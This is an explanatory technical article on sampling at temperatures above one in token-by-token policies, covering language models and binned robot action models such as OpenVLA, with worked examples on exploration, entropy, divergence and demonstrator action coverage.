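# Sampling at temperatures above one to explore rare actions, and the cost of leaving the training data

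## Policies that choose actions token by token

Temperature is a number that sets how random a model's choices are when it draws its output from a probability distribution. It matters most for language models, which write text one word fragment at a time, and for a family of robot controllers that build their actions piece by piece in the same way. A temperature of one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature above one makes unlikely choices more common, which people who train these models sometimes want, because a rare choice may be the one that solves the task. However, the model also starts making choices that nothing in its training data supported.

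The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy takes the current situation (the state) and returns a probability for each action the system could take next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), maps these terms onto a language model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. The next state is the old state with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from sampling the token. In contrast, a robot's state consists of camera images, joint positions and an instruction, and physics determines what the cameras show after the robot moves.

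A rollout is one run of a policy, sampled from start to finish. A language model's rollout is a whole answer, and a robot's is one attempt at a task, which ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in the language model Llama 3). Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ:

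pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

At a temperature of one, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, because the ratio of two probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). The sampler divides each logit by the temperature T before taking the exponential, so a T above one shrinks these differences and flattens the distribution.

The policy then draws a token, appends it to its input and repeats. A model that works this way is autoregressive, and the chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole sequence:

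p(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This identity does not assume that the tokens are independent, which is the advantage of choosing them in order. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and each route needs its own wrist angle. A policy that drew position and angle independently could combine the left-hand position with the right-hand angle and hit the obstacle. An autoregressive policy draws the position first, then an angle that suits it.

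The product of the token probabilities also shrinks quickly. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of seven steps, the policy produces that exact sequence only 48% of the time.

### A robot command as seven tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Motor commands are continuous numbers, but a vocabulary is a finite list of tokens, so the policy needs a way to convert between them. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a recipe, adapted from an earlier Google model, for an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each step, the model receives an instruction and a single camera image, with no memory of earlier images, and outputs seven numbers. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) lists these as three displacements of the robot's hand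 (x, y and z), three rotations (roll, pitch and yaw) and the state of the gripper.

OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a motor command into 256 equal bins, so each number becomes an integer from 0 to 255. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the values in the training data, so that outliers don't widen the bins. The tokenizer inherited from the language model had only 100 spare slots, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with the bins. The model then generates a motor command as seven tokens, the same way it generates text.

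If a sideways displacement is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and divided into 256 bins, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and a displacement of 0.30 falls in bin 166. If the policy draws bin 167 instead, the hand's position changes by less than half a percent of the full range, which is too little to matter in most tasks. If it draws bin 20, the hand moves in the opposite direction at close to full stretch. The size of a mistake therefore depends on how far the drawn bin is from the right one. This is not true of tokens in an ordinary vocabulary, where neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated words and a slip of one place can turn a sentence into nonsense.

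The softmax treats the 256 bins as unrelated labels, so the model has to learn from data that bin 166 resembles bin 167. Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer*, count this among the drawbacks of binning and replace the bins with a continuous distribution. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, kept the bins but gave neighbouring ones vocabulary symbols that already resembled each other, so that training began with some of the ordering in place. They report that pre-training took 9,216 GPU-hours, against 50,000 for another company's robot model. The two models differ in much besides their tokens, so the gap is weak evidence of how much computing time the ordering itself saved.

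Some evidence suggests that trained policies learn the ordering of action bins. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* measured how often a fine-tuned OpenVLA predicted the exact bin and how often it came within five bins. Compared with the original model, the exact-match rate fell slightly, while the rate within five bins rose significantly. This would be expected if the model's uncertainty spreads mostly over adjacent bins, though the test covers only one model and one dataset.

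Binning is the most common way to represent actions in VLAs, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an alternative, FAST+, which compresses commands into fewer tokens with a frequency transform and the same merging procedure that builds text vocabularies. A FAST+ token can stand for a whole pattern of movement, so these tokens don't have neighbours in the way bins do. In *Autoregressive Action Sequence Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting one token at a time is too slow for high-frequency control, and they predict several per step. Other VLAs have no action tokens and generate continuous commands by diffusion or a related method, as *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual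 RL* (2025) notes, so they have no action logits to divide by a temperature.

### Learning by imitation

Most robot policies are first trained by imitation. In behaviour cloning, people operate the robot by hand while the system records what it observes and what they do. Training then adjusts the policy to assign high probability to the recorded actions. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a recorded action a in state s is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of that action. The loss is summed over every token in the data. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens rather than its own. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note the standard result that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the demonstrator's policy to the learned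 one.

A perfect clone reproduces the frequencies of the operator's actions. Suppose 1,000 recordings pass through much the same state, and the operator reached for a can from the left in 950 of them and from the right in 50. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when the policy gives the left a probability of 0.95 and the right 0.05. Giving the left 0.99 would raise the loss to 0.24, so the loss does not favour exaggerating the majority. The policy concentrates on frequent actions because the data does. Any probability given to an action the operator never took leaves less for the recorded actions and raises the loss, so training pushes that action's logit down.

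In real training, states seldom repeat exactly, so the network has to generalise from a few rare examples surrounded by many common ones. It also goes over the same data repeatedly. OpenVLA trained for 27 passes, and its performance on real robots kept rising until it picked the demonstrator's exact token more than 95% of the time on the training data. A policy that accurate probably has little spread left in its token distributions for the situations it trained on.

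### Learning from success and failure

A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations has no obvious way to outperform its demonstrator. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a recipe the field is converging on: start from a model that already handles images and text, pre-train it on data from many robots, fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task, then optionally apply reinforcement learning. According to the review, reinforcement learning is mainly what lifts policies above the level of their human operators.

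The reward is often binary. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), for example, a rollout earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. Language-model training on mathematics or code often works the same way, with a program that checks the final answer.

One number at the end of a long rollout gives little guidance about which tokens helped. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, handles this by comparison. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout i receives an advantage:

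Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes tokens more likely if they come from rollouts with positive advantage and less likely if they come from rollouts with negative advantage. With eight attempts and one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do for any group of rollouts.

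If all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group has used robot or computer time but adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, stress that the zero is exact, so collecting more such groups doesn't help.

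The probability that a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures, and is therefore useful, depends on the policy's success rate μ and the group size N. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) gives it as 1 − μ^N − (1 − μ)^N. With eight rollouts, this is 99% at a success rate of one half, under 8% at one in a hundred, and under 1% at one in a thousand. When success is rare, even the useful groups provide a poor training signal, because the whole update rests on the one or two rollouts that succeeded, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) observes. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and relative test performance. That fits the argument, but a weaker model will also fail more often for reasons unrelated to exploration, so the correlation does not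 establish the direction of causation.

Yang, Cai and colleagues analyze a toy task with H consecutive steps, where the policy takes the one useful action at each step with probability ε. A rollout succeeds with probability ε^H. With five steps and ε at 0.1, the first success takes about 100,000 rollouts on average, or 12,500 groups of eight. With ε at 0.2, it takes about 390 groups. A modest change in how often the policy tries an unlikely action can therefore decide whether learning starts. They also describe how this problem sustains itself in text-based household tasks. The untrained policy spends most of its probability on actions that change nothing, so the rollouts in a group fail together and provide no signal to correct the policy.

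A second reason applies even when groups contain both successes and failures. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts succeed, and one in twenty uses an unusual method that also works. By the formula of Plyusov and colleagues, a group of eight has a 66% chance of being useful for training while containing no example of the unusual method. The update then makes the successful methods that were sampled more likely, and since probabilities must sum to one, the unusual method can become less likely even though it works. In their simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct, the total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of them. They warn against applying the exact sizes to language models. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) note in *SimpleVLA-RL* that uniform demonstrations tend to leave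 robot policies with a narrow set of solutions from the start, so these policies may be more vulnerable to this problem.

None of this proves that more randomness is the right solution. The toy task assumes that the useful action is the one that gains probability, but a real policy has many unlikely actions, many of which are useless or harmful. Yang, Cai and colleagues instead get a training signal from attempts the policy has already made. When every rollout in a group fails, their method gives credit to those that reached more new observations per step.

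### Two meanings of "temperature"

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, "temperature" often refers to a weight in the training objective, not to the sampling setting. The objective is the expected reward plus α × entropy, where α is this weight and entropy measures how spread out the policy's distribution is. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. The weight shares the name because the policy that maximises this objective is a softmax over the long-run values of the actions, with α as the divisor.

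A larger α changes what the network learns, and the changed logits remain after training ends. The sampling temperature T changes only how the sampler draws from the logits and leaves the network's weights alone, so an operator can set it to 1.6 for one rollout and back to 1 for the next. From here on, "temperature" means T, the number that divides the logits at sampling.

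## What a temperature above one does to a single choice

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that the total is one again. Write p(a) for the policy's probability of a token a at a temperature of one, and q(a) for its probability at temperature T. If zₐ is the token's logit and S is the denominator of the softmax, then exp(zₐ) = S × p(a). The sampler replaces exp(zₐ) with exp(zₐ / T), which is exp(zₐ) raised to the power 1/T, and therefore equals S^(1/T) × p(a)^(1/T). The factor S^(1/T) is the same for every token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled:

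q(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

The three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so we take the square root of each probability, which gives 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300. Dividing each by their sum, 1.61, gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Dividing the logits by two and applying the softmax gives the same probabilities.

The formula applies temperature to one token at a time. This differs from tempering the probability of a whole sequence, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) shows with a two-token example.

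### What changes and what stays the same

For any two tokens a and b, the denominator cancels, which leaves a simple rule for their odds:

q(a) / q(b) = (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T)

A temperature of 1.6 raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/1.6, or 0.625. Odds of 10 to 1 become about 4 to 1, and odds of a million to 1 become about 5,600 to 1. The first odds shrink by a factor of about 2.4 and the second by about 178, so the rarest tokens gain proportionally the most.

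Temperature does not change which of two tokens is more likely, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power keeps the larger one larger. A policy that always picks its most likely token therefore behaves the same at every temperature. However, a group of rare tokens can become more likely in total than a common token, even though each token in the group remains less likely than the common one.

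A token with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, since zero to any positive power is zero. A softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero, so zeros come from a separate rule that bars some tokens before sampling. For example, a rule might limit a robot policy to its 256 action bins. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the set of allowed tokens as a separate setting from the temperature, which controls how probability is divided among those tokens.

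As T grows without limit, 1/T approaches zero, and every positive probability raised to that power approaches one. In the limit, the distribution is uniform over the policy's support, the set of tokens with non-zero probability, so it no longer reflects what the policy learned about which of those actions are better. With 256 bins in the support, each has a probability of 0.39%.

### The price of extra entropy

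Of the many ways to flatten a distribution, raising the temperature produces the most entropy for a given departure from the original policy. Picking a token uniformly at random on every tenth draw, for example, also flattens the distribution, but it produces less entropy for the same departure.

To state this precisely, let r be any candidate distribution over the tokens. Its entropy is H(r) = −Σ r(a) log r(a). Its departure from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖p) = Σ r(a) log(r(a) / p(a)), which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Now suppose we want a small divergence and a large entropy, and we value each unit of entropy at T − 1 units of divergence. The quantity to minimise is:

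J(r) = KL(r‖p) − (T − 1) H(r)

Writing out both terms and collecting the copies of Σ r(a) log r(a) gives:

J(r) = T Σ r(a) log r(a) − Σ r(a) log p(a) = T Σ r(a) log( r(a) / p(a)^(1/T) )

The power formula lets us replace p(a)^(1/T) with Z × q(a), where Z is the denominator Σ_b p(b)^(1/T). This turns the expression into:

J(r) = T × KL(r‖q) − T log Z

The last term doesn't depend on r. The first is never negative and is zero only when r = q, so the tempered distribution q is the unique minimizer.

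It also follows that no distribution with the same or smaller divergence from p has more entropy than q. Such a distribution would have a lower J than q, which contradicts the proof. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace this property to 1957 work by the physicist Edwin Jaynes and cite it as the reason to regard temperature as a principled way to explore.

T − 1 is the rate at which divergence grows as entropy increases. At T = 1.2, a small further increase in entropy adds 0.2 units of divergence per unit of entropy, and at T = 1.6 it adds 0.6. At T = 1 the rate is zero, so the first small increase in entropy adds almost no divergence.

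*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same distribution by maximising the expected logit plus T times the entropy. The entropy's weight is T here, rather than T − 1, but the two results agree. KL(r‖p) includes the entropy of r with a minus sign, so penalising divergence already rewards entropy with a weight of one, and the separate entropy term only has to supply the other T − 1.

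Their derivation also explains why the softmax never reaches zero. The slope of x log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability onto a token with zero probability always improves the objective. Every token in the vocabulary, including those that would be nonsense, therefore keeps some chance of being drawn, which they call a "heavy tail" problem.

The optimality property is limited because entropy increases just as much when probability moves to a useless token as when it moves to an equally likely useful one. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe high-temperature exploration as broader but undirected.

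A more general objective shows what direction would require. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous control, start from an objective that adds an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each action will lead to. With a weight τ on entropy and a weight λ on divergence from the policy that collected the data, the best distribution is:

r(a) ∝ exp( Q(a) / (τ + λ) ) × p(a)^(λ / (τ + λ))

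If λ is 1 and τ is T − 1, the exponent on p is 1/T. If Q is also the same for every action, the first factor cancels and the power formula is left. Raising the sampling temperature is therefore optimal under this objective when nothing is known about which actions are better. A policy with good estimates of Q can strongly favor the better actions. At T = 1.6, an action whose Q is five units above the others has its odds relative to them multiplied by about 23. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, and Sanokowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this.

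### One useful action among 256 bins

How a temperature above one affects a rare but useful action depends on what other actions are rare. In an invented example, a robot policy chooses among 256 bins for one number in its motor command. The most likely bin has a probability of 0.90 and the second most likely has 0.09. A third bin, with a probability of 0.001, would solve a task that the first two would not. The other 253 bins are useless and share the remaining 0.009 equally, so each has a probability of about 0.000036.

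At T = 1.6, the four terms in the denominator are 0.936 for the favourite, 0.222 for the runner-up, 0.0133 for the useful bin and 0.419 for the 253 useless bins together. They add up to 1.591, and dividing each by this total gives the third row of the table.

| Temperature | Favourite | Runner-up | Rare useful bin | 253 useless bins | Useless draws per useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.10% | 0.9% | 9 |
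| 1.2 | 83% | 12% | 0.29% | 4.5% | 16 |
| 1.6 | 59% | 14% | 0.84% | 26% | 31 |
| 2.2 | 26% | 9% | 1.16% | 64% | 56 |
| No limit | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 99% | 253 |

Exploration works here in that the policy draws the useful bin more often, about once in 119 attempts at T = 1.6 compared with about once in 1,000 at T = 1. That is a large gain if attempts take few resources and failures are harmless.

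However, the useless bins gain probability faster. Between T = 1 and T = 1.6, the useful bin becomes 8.4 times as likely, while the 253 others become 29 times as likely. Each of the others is 28 times rarer than the useful bin at T = 1, but only about 8 times rarer at T = 1.6. Their combined probability therefore rises from 9 to 31 times that of the useful bin. Together they also become more likely than the runner-up, which none of them could do alone.

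The useful bin's share peaks at about 1.16%, or one in 86 draws, near T = 2.2 and then falls towards 0.39%. Raising T makes an action more likely only while the log of its original probability is below the average original log probability of the tokens being drawn. As T rises, the useless bins make up more of the draws, which lowers that average until it reaches the useful bin's log probability and the bin's share starts to fall. The runner-up peaks earlier, near T = 1.5.

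In the same example, raising the temperature increases entropy but also moves the distribution further from the original policy. At T = 1, the entropy is 0.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), equivalent to a uniform choice among about 1.5 options. At T = 1.2, it rises to 0.82 nats, or about 2.3 options, with a divergence of only 0.05 nats from the original policy. At T = 1.6, the entropy is 2.44 nats, or about 11 options, and the divergence is 0.72 nats.

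Equal steps in T therefore don't have equal effects. Yang and colleagues prove in *Let It Calm* that entropy never falls as T rises, and they show that its rate of increase is the variance of the logits under the tempered distribution, divided by T³. In the example, raising T by 0.1 adds roughly 0.14 nats of entropy near T = 1 and 0.46 nats near T = 1.6. The useless bins have logits far below the favourite's, so drawing them more often raises the variance.

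Most of that divergence is not needed to make the bin that solves the task more likely. If that bin were known in advance, the sampler could give it the same 0.84% and shrink all the others in proportion, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats, roughly a seventieth of the divergence from temperature. There would be little need to explore in that case, because the solution would already be known.

A fairer comparison is with a method that has no more information about which bin is useful, such as picking a bin uniformly at random on 26% of draws and following the original policy on the rest. The useless bins again receive about 26% of the draws, but the useful bin gets only 0.18%, compared with 0.84% under temperature. Temperature selects the useful bin almost five times as often because it still uses the policy's ranking, which places that bin well above the other 253. If the policy had given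 it the same probability as the others, this advantage would disappear.

### Why a bell curve behaves differently

The useless bins in the example form a flat tail, in which a bin next to the favourite is no more likely than one at the far end of the range. Many controllers with continuous actions behave quite differently, because they draw their actions from a Gaussian, or bell curve. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²). The power formula also works for continuous densities, and raising this one to the power 1/T gives:

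exp(−(x − m)² / 2Tσ²)

This is another Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of Tσ², so the standard deviation grows only by the square root of T, a factor of about 1.26 at T = 1.6. The probability of landing more than three original standard deviations from the mean rises from 0.27% to about 1.8%, a factor of between six and seven, compared with 29 for the flat tail.

The difference comes from how many options there are at each level of rarity. A Gaussian's log probability falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so each further step out is much rarer than the last, and only a narrow band of actions is rare but still likely enough to be sampled. In the flat tail, 253 options are equally rare, so their probabilities rise together. In an intermediate case, the log probability falls in a straight line on both sides of the mean. The distribution's width is then multiplied by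 T, and at T = 1.6 the mass beyond three original standard deviations rises from 1.4% to 7.1%.

For a robot, a bell-shaped distribution also keeps the errors small. If the policy centres a bell curve on bin 166 with a standard deviation of four bins, T = 1.6 widens this to about five. Bin 20, which sends the hand in the opposite direction, is still so improbable that the policy will never draw it in practice. With the flat tail, bin 20 has about a one in 960 chance at T = 1.6, the same as any other useless bin.

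A trained policy might well combine the two, with a bell curve around the right bin and a thin floor of probability. Suppose the floor holds 0.9% of the probability, spread evenly over all 256 bins, and the rest follows the bell curve with a standard deviation of four bins. The policy then lands 16 or more bins from the centre on 0.8% of draws at T = 1 and about 11% at T = 1.6. The floor hardly affects behaviour at a temperature of one, but it accounts for almost all of the large errors at 1.6. The floor's share grows less here than in the earlier example because the bell curve already covers many moderately likely bins, which also gain probability at the higher temperature and leave less for the floor.

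A fine-tuned OpenVLA usually misses by only a few bins, as noted earlier, which suggests a bell-like centre. This is weak evidence about the floor, because a floor of under 1% would barely change how often the policy's top choice is right. An operator can measure the floor directly, since the sampler already computes a probability for every bin.

### The same temperature on different models

The number of options matters as well as the shape of the distribution. If n tokens share a total probability of ε equally, their combined term in the denominator is ε^(1/T) × n^(1 − 1/T). At T = 1, the second factor is one, so n makes no difference. When T is above one, the term grows with n even if ε stays the same.

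A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3's, could have the same three leading probabilities as in the example, with the remaining 0.9% spread evenly over the other tokens. At T = 1.2 those other tokens receive about 12% of the draws, compared with 4.5% for the robot. At T = 1.6 they receive 79%, and the useful token's share falls slightly, from 0.27% at T = 1.2 to 0.24%. The same increase in temperature made the robot's useful bin almost three times as common.

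This calculation probably overstates the danger for real language models, because most tokens in a given context are far less likely than an even split of 0.9% would imply. It still suggests why people who sample from large vocabularies often cut off the tail before drawing a token.

The effect of a given temperature also depends on how far apart training has left the model's logits. If one model's logits are exactly twice another's, the first model at T = 1.6 has the same distribution as the second at T = 0.8, so it is still more predictable than the second is at T = 1. A policy trained for many passes over its demonstrations, as OpenVLA was, may therefore need a higher temperature to reach the same entropy, but raising the temperature doesn't help if the extra entropy comes from the floor.

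Some evidence from practice suggests that good settings differ between models. In *Let It Calm*, Yang and colleagues lower the temperature from 1.2 as each answer proceeds, and they tuned the minimum separately for each model size. They chose 0.1 for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 0.8 for one with 7 billion, because very low temperatures led the larger model to give plausible but wrong solutions. These values concern the low end of a schedule and only a few models, so they don't show how far above one to go. Comparing models at equal entropy, or at an equal share of probability outside the leading tokens, would be more informative than comparing them at equal T.

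## Rare, unseen and impossible actions: what "support" means

In the example with 256 bins, we knew that one rare bin solved the task and 253 others were useless, but a real policy gives only the probability of each bin. A bin at 0.1% might be a movement the operator uses occasionally, one the operator uses fairly often but happened not to use during recording, or a mistake. A higher temperature makes all of these more likely to be sampled, though only some are worth trying.

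Researchers discuss this problem in terms of support, the set of actions to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. The term often causes confusion because it can mean the support of the demonstrator, the dataset or the trained network, and these differ.

### Three sets of actions

The demonstrator's support in a state is the set of all actions the operator might take there, including those taken only one time in a thousand. Nobody observes this set directly. The dataset contains only the actions the operator took during recording, so it usually covers only part of the support.

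Strictly speaking, the network's support is the entire set of allowed tokens, because the softmax never outputs an exact zero. The support is therefore useless for describing what the network learned. A more informative set includes only the tokens with probability above some cut-off.

These sets can differ even in a simple case. If the operator reaches for a can from the left 95% of the time and from the right 5%, there is a 13% chance that 40 recordings passing through that state all go left. The reach from the right is then in the demonstrator's support but missing from the data. The network may still give it a noticeable probability because it learned the reach from a similar scene with a bottle. It may also give some probability to bins between the two routes, which would drive the gripper into the can.

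Different papers choose different cut-offs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) counts an action as supported if the data-collecting policy chooses it with a probability above a fixed threshold. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) uses a relative threshold. The method clones the data-collecting policy, divides each action's probability by that of the most likely action, and keeps the actions whose ratio exceeds the threshold.

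In the 256-bin example, this ratio is 0.1 for the runner-up, 0.0011 for the rare useful bin and 0.00004 for each useless one. A threshold of 0.05 would keep the two common bins but discard the rare one that solves the task. A threshold of 0.0005 would keep all three and discard the other 253, but we could choose that threshold only because we already knew which rare bin was useful.

The network's own confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) review several studies of language models and conclude that a low pre-training loss does not predict good results after fine-tuning. A low loss can even accompany worse results, because the model becomes overconfident.

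### Three reasons for a low probability

An action may have a low probability because the demonstrator rarely chose it. If the operator reached from the right in 50 of 1,000 recordings, the rate is about 5%. There is enough data to estimate it well, and the true rate probably lies between 3.7% and 6.4%.

There may also be too little data to tell whether the demonstrator would ever take an action. If only ten recordings pass through the state and all of them go left, a clone that matches those frequencies gives going right a probability of zero, but a demonstrator who goes right a quarter of the time would still produce ten lefts in a row about 6% of the time. If 1,000 recordings all go left, any rate of going right above 0.3% becomes implausible. The low-density region consists of actions that the demonstrator would sometimes take but that appear seldom or never in the data.

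Finally, the action may be wrong, with a small probability left over from training. Training pushes down an unrecorded token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so the push weakens as the probability shrinks, and no finite amount of training brings the probability to zero.

The power formula changes an action's probability in the same way regardless of why the action is unlikely. If three bins each start at 0.1% for three different reasons, they all rise by the same factor at any given T. The formula therefore doesn't justify describing a temperature above one as sampling the boundary of the support, meaning actions that are unusual but not absurd.

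The description is partly true, because a wrong action that starts out less likely than a rare good one stays less likely as the temperature rises. But the 256-bin example had so many useless bins that most of the extra randomness went to actions well past any boundary.

The probabilities also don't show how much data they are based on. A zero from ten visits means something different from a zero from 1,000, but the sampler receives the same number in both cases. Wagenmaker and colleagues base a theory of pre-training on this difference.

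### Demonstrator action coverage

Wagenmaker and colleagues ask what a pre-trained policy needs if reinforcement learning is to improve it later. Most methods run the policy and learn from the rewards, so an action that the policy never takes teaches them nothing. Write π^β for the demonstrator's policy. A policy π achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter γ > 0 if, for every state s, step h and action a:

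π_h(a | s) ≥ γ × π^β_h(a | s)

With γ = 0.1, if the operator takes an action once in 20 times, the policy must take it at least once in 200. Finding a given demonstrator action can therefore require up to 1/γ times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator, so a larger γ reduces the samples needed for later training.

Coverage is a minimum requirement, because without it reinforcement learning can fail even to match the demonstrator. It does not guarantee improvement, since the policy may sample a good action too rarely for training to reinforce it. Coverage also applies only to actions within the demonstrator's support, which may not include the best action available.

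The theory treats the policy as a table. For each state and step, the clone's probability of taking an action is the number of times the demonstrator took it there divided by the number of visits. In states that never appear in the data, all actions are equally likely. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues that, with n demonstrations, S states and episodes of H steps, the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about H²S log n / n. No method can do better than about H²S / n in the worst case, so the clone is close to optimal by that measure, but it can still have no coverage at all.

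### What cloning leaves out

The proof of their Proposition 2 uses a game with one step and three actions, A, B and C. Action A always gives a reward of 0. Either B or C gives a reward of 1, and the learner isn't told which. The demonstrator plays B and C with probability 2ε each and A the rest of the time, for an average reward of 2ε.

The probability that n demonstrations contain neither B nor C is (1 − 4ε)^n. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator plays B and C 2% of the time each, and the chance that neither has appeared after 16 demonstrations is still 52%. In that case, the clone plays A every time and earns nothing. The demonstrator earns 0.02 on average, and the best policy would earn 1.

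Running the clone for longer does not help, because every rollout plays A and gets zero reward whether the rewarded action is B or C. The two possible games therefore produce identical records, and a learner with only these records has to guess. In at least one of the games, its expected reward is at least one half below the best policy's, regardless of the number of rollouts.

The proposition concerns the clone at its original probabilities, but we can infer that changing the sampling temperature would not help a table-based clone. Actions with zero probability keep zero probability at every T, so the clone still plays A every time and the same proof applies.

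A neural network with a softmax avoids this problem because it keeps some probability on B and C. If it gives each of them 0.1%, sampling at T = 2 raises this to about 3% each. The policy then tries one of the two about once in 17 attempts instead of once in 500, and the learner soon finds out which one is rewarded. The extra randomness does almost no harm here because the game has only one step and action A earns no reward.

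### The price of the same noise everywhere

Proposition 3 considers a clone with uniform noise. The policy follows the clone with probability 1 − α and picks one of the A available actions uniformly at random with probability α. Every action has probability at least α/A, so coverage is never zero. But α has to be small enough not to ruin what the clone already does well.

The proof uses a game with two actions in which noise is harmful in a common state but necessary in a rare one. Half of all episodes start in the common state, where the demonstrator always takes the safe action. The policy earns a reward of 1 there only if it does the same at every step, because taking the other action once moves it permanently to a state with no reward.

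The other episodes start in one of many other states, each roughly half as common as the one before. In these states, the demonstrator takes each of the two actions half the time, and one action earns slightly more reward. Among n demonstrations, one of these states appears about once on average. There is at least a 9% chance that it appears exactly once and the demonstrator takes the worse action. The clone then has zero probability of taking the better action in that state.

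For example, if episodes last 100 steps, noise on 0.1% of choices causes the policy to make at least one mistake in about 5% of the episodes that start in the common state. In the rare state, the policy takes the better action with a probability of only 0.05%, compared with 50% for the demonstrator, so γ is 0.001. Raising the noise to 10% of choices would increase that probability to 5%, but the policy would then avoid mistakes in only 0.6% of the episodes that start in the common state.

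More generally, keeping the reward shortfall below ε requires α to be at most 32ε, which limits γ to at most 64ε/A. If the noisy policy must match the clone's guarantee as an imitator, its coverage cannot exceed roughly (1/A) × H²S log n / n. This limit shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, because more data raises the standard the noisy policy must meet. The result concerns how seldom the policy samples the better action. Missing that action loses very little reward in this game, since the state is so rare.

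A neural policy sampled at a high temperature is closer to this case than to Proposition 2, though this is again an inference. The policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and the same T applies in every state, so a high T adds randomness where the clone is already right as well as where it is uncertain.

The comparison is not exact, because temperature preserves the network's ranking and adds less randomness where the logits are far apart. That would be an advantage if the logits were far apart only in familiar states, but a network trained until it reproduces nearly every recorded token may also be confident in states that appeared only once in its data. Temperature would then add the least randomness in the states where the most is needed for coverage.

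### Noise in proportion to uncertainty

The clone is a single best guess about the demonstrator. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead average over all the demonstrators that could have produced the data, weighting each by how plausible the data make it. If every possible demonstrator starts out equally plausible, the average for an action is simple to compute:

(times the demonstrator took the action + 1) / (visits to the state + A)

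For a state with two actions, left and right, the table compares the probability of going right under the clone, the clone at a temperature of two, and this average.

| Data for the state | Clone | Clone at T = 2 | Average over demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 visit, went left | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 1,000 visits, always left | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 visits, right 50 times | 5% | 19% | 5.1% |

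Temperature changes only the 5% rate, which the data already gave a good estimate of. The average barely changes that rate and adds randomness in the state visited only once, where the demonstrator's usual action is unknown.

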